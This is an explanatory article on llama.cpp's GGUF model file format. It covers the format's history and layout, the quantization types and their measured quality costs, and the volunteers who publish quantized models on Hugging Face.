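# GGUF, llama.cpp's model file format, and the quantized models published on Hugging Face

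## Why llama.cpp replaced its GGML model files with GGUF in August 2023

GGUF is a file format for language models. A single GGUF file holds what the program llama.cpp needs to load a model on an ordinary computer: the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training; the vocabulary into which it splits text; and a set of named settings. The llama.cpp project adopted the format in August 2023, and new versions of the program could no longer open the GGML files users already had.

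At its simplest, a machine learning model is a file or a collection of files containing an architecture and its weights (Boykis, 2024). Companies that release an open-weight model publish those weights for anyone to download. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model less exact but small enough for inference to be practical on small machines.

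Meta released its LLaMA model in February 2023. The following month, Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp to run it on consumer hardware. The main goal in the original README, which Willison quotes in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, was to run the model "using 4-bit quantization on a MacBook". llama.cpp is built on ggml, a C library for tensor arithmetic that Gerganov had begun the year before. A tensor here is a named array of weights, such as one layer's matrix.

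### The three older formats

GGML, in capitals, is also the name of the first file format that llama.cpp used. GGMF and GGJT followed within weeks. The historical notes in *gguf.md*, ggml's specification of GGUF, describe the layout that all three shared. Each file began with a magic number (a few fixed bytes that identify the file type), followed by a list of settings, the vocabulary, and then the tensors.

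GGML had no version number. GGMF added one, and a score for each vocabulary entry to help split text correctly. GGJT changed where the tensors were stored in the file so that llama.cpp could use the operating system's mmap feature.

When a program loads a file in the ordinary way, the operating system reads the bytes from disk into its own cache and then copies them into the program's memory. For a model of many gigabytes, the two copies compete for the same RAM. With mmap, the operating system maps the file's bytes to a range of memory addresses, and the program uses them there without making a second copy. The layout on disk must match the layout the program needs in memory, because nothing rearranges the bytes during loading.

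The first llama.cpp files did not meet that condition. Justine (2023), the volunteer who wrote the new format, GGJT, describes the largest LLaMA model as eight files of 4.8 GB each, with the tensors split across them. llama.cpp reassembled the tensors every time it started. The new conversion script did so once and wrote a single 38 GB file. In the old format, the tensors also began wherever the vocabulary ended, which was at an odd address half the time. GGJT fixed this smaller fault by rounding their positions up to a multiple of 32 bytes.

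An earlier attempt to use mmap without changing the file format had improved loading time by only 18%. With the new format, Justine reported loading 100 times faster in half the memory. That speedup depended on the operating system still having the file in its cache, and users still had to wait while the model processed the prompt. But the gain was large enough to justify a new format. llama.cpp's *Make loading weights 10-100x faster*, the code change that introduced it, opened with a warning that it was a breaking change. Users had to run a migration script on their existing files, and many could not start again from Meta's originals because they had deleted them to save disk space.

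GGJT then changed incompatibly twice in May 2023. Its versions 1, 2 and 3 have the same layout, but the later ones encode the quantized weights differently. The first change, on 12 May, rearranged the 4-bit weights, which are stored two to a byte in blocks of 32. Previously, the first weight in a block shared a byte with the second, and the third with the fourth. Afterwards, the first shared a byte with the seventeenth, and the second with the eighteenth. An old file was therefore still the right size, but the new code would have read most of its weights in the wrong order. The developers raised the version number and made the program refuse such files. llama.cpp's *ggml : remove bit shuffling* reports that, for the smallest LLaMA model in the basic 4-bit encoding, the time per token fell from 56 to 50 milliseconds on four processor threads, while the file stayed at 4.0 GB.

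The second incompatible change to the format came a week later. TheBloke (2023), a volunteer who posts converted models on Hugging Face, uploaded one model on 12 May and had to upload it again on 20 May.

### Why every new setting broke old files

Changes to quantization were only part of the trouble. The list of settings was fragile in a way that no version number could cure.

philpax, in *ggml : unified file format*, the proposal that led to GGUF, wrote out such a list. It had eight values in a fixed order: vocabulary size, context length, embedding size, number of attention heads, number of layers, a figure for position encoding, a yes-or-no switch and the file type. The file held the bare values, with no names or types beside them. A program could treat the third number as the embedding size only because its programmer had hard-coded that order.

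If a developer inserted a ninth setting among the existing ones, every value after it would shift. Adding it at the end would also cause errors, because the vocabulary begins there and each vocabulary entry starts with its own length. An older program would read the new setting as the length of the first entry and misread everything that followed. A newer program opening an old file would read the first entry's length as the ninth setting and also misread the rest. The developer could raise the format's version number as a warning, but older programs would then reject the file, so compatibility would still break.

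GGML files also did not record the model's architecture, meaning the design of the network. LLaMA and GPT-NeoX, for example, are different architectures and need different calculations. A program written for one could not reliably recognise a file made for the other and reject it with a sensible error message. Each architecture had its own variant of the format and its own conversion script.

Developers had found workarounds, but these caused problems of their own. In GGML files, for instance, they added the quantization version, multiplied by 1000, to the number for the file type. Quantization version 2 and file type 2 were therefore stored as 2002, which a programmer who didn't know the scheme would read as an unknown file type.

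### The switch and the dispute over it

philpax proposed to keep most of GGJT and replace the bare list with key-value pairs, each consisting of a name, a type and a value. Programs would look settings up by name, so their order would no longer matter. The specification took shape in ggml's pull request 302 (a pull request is a proposed change that others review before the project accepts it). Gerganov opened llama.cpp's pull request 2398, the implementation, on 26 July 2023 and merged it on 21 August, after 253 commits. It also took in a set of fixes to the tokenizer, the code that splits text into vocabulary entries, so that users would suffer one breaking change instead of two.

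ggerganov (2023) warned in *GGUF*, the opening note of that pull request, that all existing ggml models would stop working, and advised users to obtain the original model data, convert it to a 16-bit or 32-bit GGUF file and quantize that file again. Anyone who had only downloaded a small quantized file would have to download a far larger one or wait for someone else to convert and quantize the model.

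*Add script to convert GGMLv3 LLaMA models to GGUF* (KerfuffleV2, 2023) supplied a program that converted old files directly to GGUF, after a discussion in which TheBloke also took part. ("GGMLv3" was a common name for version 3 of GGJT.) Gerganov approved it on the day of the switch, though the main pull request described such conversion as "not guaranteed to work". philpax had asked for a simple utility that did not need Python and could convert files with all the required information, but this script was written in Python and covered LLaMA models. It worked best with vocabulary and settings files from the original model, because the old vocabulary did not translate perfectly.

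Some users questioned the need to drop the old format. In a forum thread, micheal65536 asked why llama.cpp could not read both, since the new format seemed to be the old one with extra metadata. The project could keep the old loader until people had converted their files. Kerfuffle, the script's author, conceded that this was possible and expected other programs to do it, but said that the formats handled vocabulary differently and would diverge further as GGUF developed. Kerfuffle added that maintaining both would slow that development, and that llama.cpp had nearly always favoured speed over compatibility.

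I think micheal65536 was right about feasibility.

Earlier in 2023 the project had done the same thing on a larger scale. llama.cpp's *Rewrite loading code to try to satisfy everyone* made the program read GGML, GGMF and GGJT files, with mmap switched off for the older two. The reply was about who should bear the burden. Leaving out a second loader saved a few volunteers time but took up the time and bandwidth of everyone with a folder of old models.

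The promise that it would not happen again made the switch to GGUF tolerable. philpax hoped that this was "the last time we have to bite this bullet", and noneabove1182 told forum readers much the same. The promise has largely held for the container, but less well for the encodings inside it, since the developers have withdrawn support for a few quantization types, such as Q4_0_4_4, that once appeared in GGUF files.

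### Why not an existing format?

ggml's specification lists five problems with the alternatives. They would have required extra software libraries, which are awkward to add to a C program. They had little or no support for 4-bit quantization. Their users had settled expectations, for example about whether a model is one file or a folder. They lacked embedded vocabularies. And ggml's developers would not have controlled their future.

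The obvious alternative to GGUF was safetensors, the format in which most open models first appear on Hugging Face, and it came up repeatedly when the GGUF proposal was discussed on ggml's issue tracker. A safetensors file describes its contents in JSON, a common text notation, and several participants disliked the idea of writing a JSON reader in C. This was one of the weaker objections, because another participant offered to define a restricted subset of safetensors that would be easy to read. Control over the format mattered more, because the quantization formats had just changed incompatibly twice in two weeks, and one participant reported that the safetensors maintainers were unwilling to add quantized types. A ggml version of safetensors might have had the same name but not opened in other programs.

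A participant from the research group EleutherAI argued for cooperation to avoid creating another format. The maintainer of a Rust library that uses ggml was sympathetic, and hoped that everyone would retire the new format and move to safetensors within a few months. According to the finished specification, however, GGUF will probably "remain necessary for the foreseeable future".

### A GGUF file from first byte to last

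The parts of a file come in this order:

| Part | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Magic number | 4 bytes | 47 47 55 46 in hexadecimal, the letters GGUF |
| Version | 4 bytes | 3 in the current format |
| Tensor count | 8 bytes | Number of tensors in the file |
| Metadata count | 8 bytes | Number of key-value pairs |
| Metadata | Varies | The key-value pairs |
| Tensor descriptions | Varies | Name, shape, type and position of each tensor |
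| Padding | 0 to 31 bytes by default | Zeros |
| Tensor data | Nearly all of the file | The weights |

Each metadata pair consists of the length of its key, the key, a code for the value's type, and the value, in that order. For example, the key `llama.block_count` with the value 32 records that a LLaMA model has 32 layers. This pair takes 37 bytes, with 8 for the length, 17 for the key, 4 for the type code and 8 for the value, a 64-bit integer. A program that doesn't use this key can still tell from the type code where the value ends and skip to the next pair. Developers can therefore add a key without breaking programs that ignore it, which the old list of settings didn't allow.

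Adding keys to GGUF doesn't require a new version number, which ggml's specification reserves for changes to the file's structure. During the 2023 discussion, someone asked for default sampling settings, which control how a program picks each next word from the model's probabilities. Others replied that the file should contain only what a program needs to load the model. By May 2026, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, the format had keys for these settings, including the order in which to apply them.

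The tensor descriptions come next. Each has a name of at most 64 bytes, up to four dimensions, a type that identifies the encoding of the weights, and an offset, which is the tensor's distance from the start of the tensor data. Every offset must be a multiple of the file's alignment. That is 32 bytes unless the key `general.alignment` sets another value. The specification gives the rule for rounding up, where A is the alignment:

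aligned offset = offset + (A − (offset mod A)) mod A

If one tensor ends at offset 1000, dividing by 32 leaves a remainder of 8, so the program that writes the file adds 32 − 8 = 24 zero bytes and starts the next tensor at 1024. The second "mod A" leaves offsets that are already multiples of 32 unchanged. For 1024, the remainder is 0 and the bracket gives 32, but 32 mod 32 is 0, so no padding is added. The same rule sets the padding before the first tensor. Because mmap places the file at an address that is a multiple of 32, tensors aligned in the file are also aligned in memory.

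To load a model, a program first reads `general.architecture`. If the value is `llama`, it selects its code for LLaMA models and reads the settings that begin with `llama.`, seven of which are required. If it has no code for the architecture, it can stop and report that to the user, which was impossible with the older formats.

The tokenizer keys specify how to turn text into numbers. `tokenizer.ggml.model` identifies the method, and `tokenizer.ggml.tokens` lists the vocabulary, with each token numbered by its position in the list. Other keys mark special tokens, such as the one that ends a sequence. `tokenizer.chat_template` can hold a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into text in the model's input format. According to the specification, llama.cpp's tokenizer may be less accurate than the original. Another key can hold a complete copy of the Hugging Face tokenizer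 file.

Last, the program matches weights to calculations by name. `token_embd.weight` is the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. `blk.0.attn_q.weight` is one of the attention matrices in the first layer, `blk.1.attn_q.weight` is the corresponding matrix in the second, and so on for the number of layers given in the metadata.

GGUF's structure has changed twice since the first version. Version 2 widened most counts and lengths from 32 to 64 bits to support larger models, and University of Freiburg course notes on reading GGUF files list the 64-bit array length as a version 2 feature. Version 3 added support for big-endian computers, which store the most significant byte of a number first, whereas most computers are little-endian and store it last. The specification provides no marker for byte order, so a program should assume a file is little-endian unless it has other information.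 The version number comes straight after the magic number, and PRONOM's *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in the UK National Archives' register of file formats, uses those two fields to recognise version 2 files.

### What the program must still supply

A GGUF file names the model's architecture but doesn't include a computation graph, the sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplication, normalization and addition, that turns an input into an output. For a `llama` model, those operations are defined in llama.cpp's code. The proposal by philpax mentioned embedding a graph in the file as a future possibility, and the specification still lists it as one, delayed because the graph format was not yet stable.

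GGUF's metadata lets developers store a new kind of model without changing the format, but nobody can run the file until someone has written code for that architecture, and every program with its own inference code needs its own version. Because this code is separate from the model file, existing files can run faster without conversion when developers speed up llama.cpp's code for their architecture.

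GGUF also has smaller gaps. Models format tool calls (requests for another program to do something, such as look up the weather) differently, and NobodyWho complains that developers of inference programs rush to write new parsing code whenever a model comes out. Models that accept images or sound usually need a second GGUF file, often about 1 GB, to process that input. Very large models may also be split into several numbered files. One participant in the 2023 discussion had asked for this because Hugging Face then limited files to 50 GB, and the largest LLaMA model exceeded that at 8 bits per weight.

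## How GGUF quantization shrinks a model and what quality it costs

Developers usually release an open model with 16 bits per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 GB. Quantization can reduce that to 5 GB or less. A GGUF file lists an encoding, or type, for each tensor. Most of llama.cpp's types store each weight as a small integer, with a scale shared by neighbouring weights.

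### Q4_0, a simple 4-bit type

To quantize a tensor to Q4_0, llama.cpp divides it into blocks of 32 weights. In each block it finds the weight of largest magnitude and divides it by −8 to get the scale, d. It then divides every weight in the block by d, adds 8 and rounds to a whole number from 0 to 15. That number, q, fits in 4 bits. To recover a weight, the program calculates

w ≈ d × (q − 8)

Suppose the weight of largest magnitude is −0.8. Then d = −0.8 / −8 = 0.1. A weight of 0.33 becomes 3.3 after the division and 11.3 after the addition, so the program stores 11 and later recovers 0.1 × (11 − 8) = 0.3. A weight of 0.79 becomes 15.9, which would round to 16. That doesn't fit in 4 bits, so the program stores 15 and recovers 0.7, a larger error.

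llama.cpp's source code defines each block as 2 bytes for d and 16 bytes for the 32 integers. That makes 18 bytes, or 144 bits, for 32 weights, so each weight takes 4.5 bits instead of the original 16. Q8_0 works in much the same way but uses 8-bit integers and takes 8.5 bits per weight.

Small blocks limit the damage from unusually large weights. If a whole tensor shared one scale, d, a single weight of −8 would raise d to 1, and every weight of 0.33 in the tensor would round to 0. In Q4_0, that large weight affects only the other 31 weights in its block. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) explains that the rounding error within a block has a variance of about d²/12. Each extra bit roughly halves d, the step between neighbouring values, and so cuts the variance to about a quarter.

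llama.cpp doesn't have to unpack the whole model to run it. When it multiplies a block of weights by a block of inputs, it temporarily converts the inputs to 8-bit integers with their own scale. It can then add up 32 products of small integers and multiply the total by the two scales. The rounding is permanent, though, and a second round of quantization adds new errors to the old ones. llama.cpp's *quantize*, the guide to its quantization tool, warns that this can severely reduce quality compared with starting from a 16-bit or 32-bit file.

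### K-quants and the mixtures behind the file names

Q4_0 spreads its 16 values around zero even when the weights in a block aren't centered there. If the weights run from −0.2 to 0.7, the values are 0.0875 apart, and five of them go unused because they lie below the smallest weight. An older alternative, Q4_1, also stores the block's minimum, so its 16 values cover only that range, in steps of 0.06. But the minimum takes another 16 bits per block, which raises the size to 5 bits per weight.

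K-quants avoid that cost by quantizing the scales and minimums too. In Q4_K, a super-block of 256 weights contains eight blocks of 32. Each block has a 6-bit scale s and a 6-bit minimum m, and the super-block has two 16-bit numbers, d and dmin, that convert them to their real sizes:

w ≈ (d × s) × q − (dmin × m)

In the example above, d × s would be about 0.06 and dmin × m about 0.2, so q = 0 gives −0.2 and q = 15 gives 0.7. Adding the minimum instead of subtracting it is a common bug, according to the documentation of C-Kernel-Engine, another project that handles these types.

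The super-block takes 4 bytes for d and dmin, 12 for the sixteen 6-bit numbers and 128 for the weights. These 144 bytes come to 4.5 bits per weight, the same as in Q4_0, but every block now has a minimum. The other K-quants use different layouts. Q6_K, for instance, has sixteen blocks of 16 weights with 8-bit scales and no minimums, and takes 6.5625 bits per weight.

K-quants are older than GGUF. llama.cpp's pull request 1684, *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations*, came well before GGUF's pull request 2398, and people used K-quants in the old GGML files.

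Q4_K is a type for a single tensor, and Q4_K_M is a recipe that assigns types to all the tensors in a model. The suffixes S, M and L stand for small, medium and large, and the larger recipes store more tensors in bigger types. For a Llama model with 32 layers, Q4_K_M uses Q4_K for most matrices and Q6_K for the output matrix. It also uses Q6_K for the attention matrix `attn_v` and the feed-forward matrix `ffn_down` in half of the layers: the first four, the last four and every third layer in between. Q4_K_S gives those two matrices extra bits only in the first four layers, where it uses Q5_K.

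The average therefore depends on the model. Q4_K_M averages 4.89 bits per weight on Llama-3.1-8B, and an older llama.cpp guide gives 4.84 for Llama 2 7B. Kurt's text gives about 4.5 bits for Q4_K_M, which is right for the Q4_K tensors but too low for the whole file. A file's size in bytes is roughly the number of weights times the average bits per weight, divided by 8. Llama-3.1-8B has 8.03 billion weights, so its Q4_K_M file takes 8.03 × 4.89 / 8 = 4.9 billion bytes, or 4.58 GiB (a GiB is 2³⁰ bytes).

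Reading a few answers is a poor way to find out what all this costs. While adding the K-quants, their author, Iwan Kawrakow, who posts as ikawrakow, had a bug in the 2-bit GPU code, and a 7-billion-weight model's responses still "looked perfectly reasonable". Only when larger models produced nonsense did the bug come to light. Developers therefore rely mostly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a test text of N tokens:

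perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position i. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/7 would have a perplexity of 7.

The recipes mix types because storing a few matrices at higher precision can lower perplexity while barely increasing file size. In *Quantization improvements for k_quants* (2023), ikawrakow changed Q4_K_S to store two matrices in each of the first two layers as Q6_K. According to llama.cpp's log entry, this increased the size of a Llama 2 file from 3.563 to 3.592 GB, less than 1%, and lowered the model's perplexity from 6.00 to 5.91.

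### Importance matrices and the IQ types

Plain quantization treats every weight in a tensor as equally important. But an error in a weight matters more if the model multiplies that weight by large inputs. To find out which weights these are, the llama-imatrix tool runs the model on sample text and averages the squared inputs to each column of each matrix. The result is the importance matrix, or imatrix. When llama.cpp then quantizes a block, it tries several scales and, in outline, keeps the one with the smallest weighted error:

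Σ hᵢ × (wᵢ − ŵᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the importance of weight i, and ŵᵢ is the value that the program will recover for it.

In the Q4_0 block with d = 0.1, −0.8 comes back as −0.8 and 0.33 as 0.3. With d = 0.11, 0.33 would come back exactly and −0.8 as −0.77, which moves the error of 0.03 from one weight to the other. If the inputs to the 0.33 weight are usually larger, d = 0.11 is the better choice. The imatrix affects only which numbers go into the GGUF file, so the user needs no extra file to run the model. llama.cpp's guide describes using an imatrix as "highly recommended".

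At about 2 bits per weight, several of the IQ types require an importance matrix. An ordinary 2-bit integer has only four values. IQ2_XXS instead uses a fixed table of 256 patterns, each of which gives the magnitudes of eight weights. For each group of eight, the file stores an 8-bit pattern number and 7 bits for the signs. (The eighth sign follows from the others, because llama.cpp makes the number of minus signs even.) Four such groups and a 4-bit scale take 64 bits for 32 weights, and a 16-bit scale for every 256 weights brings the total to 2.0625 bits per weight.

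IQ4_NL stores each weight as a 4-bit index into a table of unevenly spaced values, which are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. IQ4_XS combines that table with super-blocks and 6-bit scales to reach 4.25 bits per weight. While working on IQ4_XS, the developers also tried a 3-bit IQ type for some attention matrices. It offered a good trade-off between perplexity and size, but they removed it because it slowed text generation on an Apple M2 Max from 28.8 to 21.7 tokens per second.

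These file names can also be misleading. The smallest recipe, IQ1_S, averages 2.00 bits per weight on Llama-3.1-8B despite the 1 in its name, because llama.cpp stores the output matrix and some other tensors in larger types. The file is 1.87 GiB.

### 4-bit floating-point types

MXFP4 and NVFP4 come from hardware standards rather than from llama.cpp. Both store each weight as a 4-bit floating-point number with a sign and one of eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6). MXFP4 adds an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, for a total of 4.25 bits per weight. That scale must be a power of two, so if the ideal scale is 0.1, the nearest choices are 0.0625 and 0.125. NVFP4, which Modal's *NVFP4* describes as NVIDIA's proprietary format from June 2025, uses blocks of 16 weights and an 8-bit floating-point scale, which could be 0.1016 in the same example. It uses 4.5 bits per weight, plus one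 more scale for the whole tensor.

These formats are useful to llama.cpp because developers now train or release some models in them, and its conversion script can repack those weights into GGUF without rounding them again. *ggml : add NVFP4 quantization type support* added NVFP4 to llama.cpp in March 2026, at first without GPU code, which the developers left for separate review.

### Thirteen versions of one model

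Kurt's January 2026 evaluation compares the older types with the K-quants. Kurt used llama.cpp's own tool, without an importance matrix, to make 13 quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model, from the same 16-bit (F16) GGUF file. Each took 27 to 43 seconds to make. Kurt measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and ran five benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths problems), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), IFEval (following explicit instructions), MMLU (exam questions) and TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods). The benchmark columns are percentages, and the speeds are in tokens per second on a server with two Intel Xeon processors.

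| Type | GiB | Perplexity | GSM8K | HellaSwag | IFEval | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Mean | Prompt speed | Output speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 14.96 | 7.32 | 77.6 | 72.5 | 78.9 | 63.5 | 54.8 | 69.47 | 79.6 | 2.8 |
| Q8_0 | 7.95 | 7.33 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 78.8 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 69.41 | 71.4 | 5.0 |
| Q6_K | 6.14 | 7.35 | 78.2 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 | 54.7 | 69.23 | 59.8 | 6.3 |
| Q5_1 | 5.64 | 7.43 | 78.5 | 72.1 | 79.8 | 63.7 | 54.6 | 69.73 | 46.0 | 6.3 |
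| Q5_K_M | 5.33 | 7.40 | 78.5 | 72.3 | 78.7 | 62.8 | 54.5 | 69.36 | 58.2 | 6.9 |
| Q5_K_S | 5.21 | 7.43 | 75.7 | 72.7 | 79.5 | 63.4 | 53.9 | 69.02 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| Q5_0 | 5.21 | 7.43 | 79.1 | 72.6 | 80.1 | 63.2 | 54.6 | 69.92 | 61.4 | 6.7 |
| Q4_1 | 4.77 | 7.72 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 78.5 | 63.2 | 55.0 | 68.79 | 55.2 | 6.8 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.58 | 7.56 | 77.4 | 72.4 | 79.1 | 62.4 | 54.5 | 69.15 | 87.7 | 5.1 |
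| Q4_K_S | 4.36 | 7.62 | 77.3 | 72.8 | 80.3 | 62.1 | 53.4 | 69.17 | 92.5 | 4.7 |
| Q4_0 | 4.33 | 7.74 | 75.7 | 71.9 | 77.5 | 62.2 | 52.7 | 67.98 | 97.4 | 4.4 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.02 | 7.81 | 74.1 | 73.5 | 79.1 | 62.3 | 54.8 | 68.78 | 58.3 | 7.9 |
| Q3_K_M | 3.74 | 7.96 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 77.2 | 62.0 | 54.6 | 68.07 | 68.9 | 6.5 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.41 | 8.96 | 68.3 | 71.9 | 73.9 | 59.3 | 54.1 | 65.49 | 57.4 | 9.9 |

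Perplexity rises slowly at first as the number of bits per weight falls. It is 1.5% above the original for Q5_0, 3.3% for Q4_K_M and 22% for Q3_K_S. As designed, the 4-bit K-quants lose less quality for their size. Q4_K_S has lower perplexity than Q4_0 at almost the same size, and Q4_K_M has lower perplexity than the larger Q4_1.

The benchmarks are much noisier. The standard error on GSM8K is a little over one point, so Q4_K_M's score is indistinguishable from the original's, while Q3_K_S's nine-point loss is certainly real. Q5_0 has a higher mean score than the F16 model, but Kurt rightly warns against reading this as an improvement. The same caution should apply to Kurt's ranking of types by size and mean score, which rules out Q4_K_M because Q4_K_S is smaller and scored 69.17 against 69.15. That difference is too small to be meaningful, and Q4_K_M has the better perplexity.

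Kurt concludes that perplexity alone is not enough to choose a quantization type, citing Q5_0 and Q5_K_S, which have equal perplexity but differ by 3.4 points on GSM8K. That difference is only about twice its standard error, and with 13 types and five benchmarks, a few gaps this large should appear by chance. Kawrakow took the opposite view in *New quantization types IQ2_K, IQ3_K, IQ4_K, IQ5_K* (2024), arguing that the common benchmarks are usually less sensitive to quantization errors than perplexity and take much longer to run.

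An appendix has better evidence for Kurt's conclusion. The GSM8K scores above count a correct answer in any format. Under strict marking, which also requires the expected format, the F16 model scored 24.6%, Q4_K_M 14.5% and Q5_0 37.7%, with standard errors of about one point. So Q4_K_M was as good at maths as the original but used the expected format less often. This might not matter to a person reading the answers, but it would matter for a program that extracts them. The original followed the format only some of the time, which probably made it easy for quantization to raise or lower that rate.

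Smaller files should generate text faster, because the computer has to read nearly all the weights from memory for each token. All 13 versions did generate text faster than F16, but Q6_K beat the smaller Q4_K_M, and only three of the 13 processed prompts faster than F16. The speeds in llama.cpp's guide follow file size more closely. On Llama-3.1-8B, they rise from 29 tokens per second for F16 to 51 for Q8_0 and 72 for Q4_K_M, then level off, with Q3_K_M also at 72. Mintlify, a documentation site, says these speeds were measured on an Apple M2 Ultra. Speed depends so much on the hardware and the code for each quantization type that users are better off measuring it on their own machine.

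### Unsloth's tests of Dynamic 3.0

Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that actually came next. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token t:

KL = Σ P(t) × ln(P(t) / Q(t))

P is the probability the original model gives a token, and Q is the probability the quantized model gives it. If the original gives two tokens 90% and 10%, and the quantized model gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.037. The divergence is zero only if the probabilities are identical. Testers average it over many positions in a text. A simpler measure is top-1 agreement, the share of positions where both models have the same most likely token.

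Unsloth, a publisher of GGUF files, used these measures in August 2026 to promote Dynamic 3.0, its method for choosing each layer's type. It applied the method first to Qwen3.8-27B. Unsloth built a new set of sample text for the importance matrix, emphasizing coding agents, chat and multiple languages, and revised its choice of layers, but did no further training. It reports top-1 agreement more than 10% better than every other provider's at the same file size. Its smallest file, at 6.2 GB, is 89% smaller than the original and matches its top choice for about 72% of tokens.

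Unsloth ran these tests on its own product, but it makes a good case against its headline measure, top-1 agreement. That measure compares one token at a time and always restores the original text before the next. In real use, the model continues from its own output. If two models agreed on 90% of tokens and the disagreements were independent, they would produce the same 32 tokens only 3% of the time. Unsloth therefore compared the two models' 32-token continuations of 300 prompts, with each model always choosing the most likely token. The prompts came from coding and maths benchmarks, long documents and text in non-Latin scripts.

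This test, Divergence-300, is closer to real use, but it still measures similarity to the original model rather than quality. A quantized model that outputs a harmless synonym at the third token may never match the original again. The test's 32-token length is also very short for a coding agent.

An importance matrix can also make a model look good on text like its sample text while helping less on other text. Unsloth says that it kept the 300 prompts out of the sample, and that KL divergence also improved over its previous version on unseen Wikipedia text and code. That is a fair answer to the charge that it tested on its own sample, but less convincing evidence that the gains extend to other kinds of text, because Unsloth tuned the sample for coding and multilingual use and then drew many test prompts from the same areas. The gains were also small for larger files, where Unsloth still uses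 its older method.

### Choosing a bit width

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Kurt's results support Q4_K_M or Q4_K_S as a default. Going from Q4_K_S to Q3_K_L saves only a third of a GiB and lowers the maths score by about three points. A 5-bit type is a reasonable use of spare memory, but Q8_0 is 1.8 GiB larger than Q6_K and its perplexity is only 0.02 lower. Files made with a good importance matrix may do better than Kurt's, especially at 3 bits and below.

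Other models may need more bits. In Kawrakow's 2024 tests, Llama 3.1 70B needed about one more bit per weight than Llama 2 70B for the same relative loss in perplexity. Advice from 2023 that 3 bits was enough could therefore be wrong for a later model of the same size. For a few models, the comparison with 16 bits no longer makes sense. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with 4-bit integer weights, so *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* describes a file with 4.55 bits per weight as "full size".

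Kurt's benchmarks use fairly short English prompts, and Kurt leaves longer contexts to future work. Kurt also cites research in which very low bit widths were especially risky for models that reason at length before they answer, although much of the research on quantization uses methods other than GGUF's. Perplexity on Wikipedia text doesn't cover these cases either. Qwen's developers say in their llama.cpp guide that such text is not a good test for chat models, and they recommend a dataset similar to the intended use. Someone who wants a model for Korean contracts or long Python files would learn more from comparing 4-bit and 8-bit versions on a few dozen examples than from any of the scores above.

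## The people who publish GGUF versions of open models on Hugging Face

Most people who run GGUF files download them ready-made from Hugging Face, a website where developers and volunteers publish models. The people who make these files, called quantizers, usually had no part in training the models.

### From the original weights to a GGUF file

llama.cpp's guide uses Llama-3.1-8B as its example. Meta released the model as a folder with four safetensors files of weights, a settings file and several tokenizer files. A quantizer downloads the folder and runs `convert_hf_to_gguf.py`, a script that comes with llama.cpp. The script gives the tensors the names that llama.cpp expects, turns the settings and vocabulary into GGUF metadata, and writes everything to one 16-bit file.

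The quantizer may then compute an importance matrix with `llama-imatrix`. Next, they run `llama-quantize` on the 16-bit file once for each size they want to offer. Finally, they upload the results to a new repository, a folder with its own page on Hugging Face, and write a model card, the description that visitors see there. A user chooses one file to download.

The commands are short, but large models need a lot of disk space. llama.cpp's guide lists the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 at 280.9 GB in its original form and 43.1 GB in Q4_K_M. The larger figure assumes 32 bits per weight. Even at 16 bits, a publisher needs about 140 GB for the original, another 140 GB for the 16-bit GGUF file, and more space for each quantized version.

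Uploading takes time too. TheBloke's 12 versions of Llama 2 7B total 51 GB, which would take nearly six hours to upload at 20 megabits per second. In Hugging Face's *Model Requests*, another volunteer did not accept models with more than 11 billion weights, citing a lack of hardware and time, and apologized for a slow and unstable upload connection.

Converting some models also required knowledge of llama.cpp's code. InstructLab's *Optional*, a guide to conversion, told readers to edit the conversion script by hand so that it stored the token table a second time as the output matrix. Few people who just wanted to chat with a model would have done that. Once one person had converted and published the model, everyone else could download a file of about 4 GB.

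### TheBloke

In 2023 the GGUF version of an open model usually came from TheBloke, whose real name is Tom Jobbins. Another quantizer, maddes8cht, called him the unofficial go-to source for quantized models in a September 2023 post, *theBloke's Impact*. The post praised his speed and documentation, and said that nobody else offered a complete set of sizes for every model.

TheBloke's model card for *Llama-2-7B-GGUF* listed each of the 12 files with its size, the memory it needed and a recommendation. The card also named nine programs and libraries that could open the files, gave commands for downloading a single file, and linked to Meta's original model and to his versions in GPTQ and AWQ, two quantization formats for graphics cards.

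Some of the advice was rough. Every memory figure is exactly 2.5 GB more than the file size, so he evidently added a fixed allowance, even though longer conversations need more memory. He also described Q4_0 as having "very high quality loss" and recommended the smaller Q3_K_M instead. In Kurt's later tests of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, Q4_0 had lower perplexity than Q3_K_M, which suggests that it lost less quality.

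After llama.cpp dropped support for GGML files in August 2023, users needed replacements, so TheBloke converted older models to GGUF as well as new ones. In *LLaMA 65B*, he reissued the largest of Meta's original LLaMA models as GGUF, half a year after Meta released it. He explained in his model cards that llama.cpp no longer supported GGML and stated which version of llama.cpp the new files required.

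He paid for the work partly with donations through Patreon and Ko-fi, and he thanks more than 100 patrons by name in the Llama 2 card. Donors got priority support and access to a private chat room. In the card, he also credits a grant from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023) announced the firm's grants for open-source AI developers on 30 August, nine days after the switch to GGUF. The firm did not require a financial return from recipients.

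Even so, TheBloke couldn't keep up with everything. According to maddes8cht, he answered requests promptly and helpfully, but waiting times grew as people released more variants of Llama 2. He rarely covered Falcon and MPT, two model families with freer licences, so maddes8cht began to quantize those and found the work rewarding but tedious.

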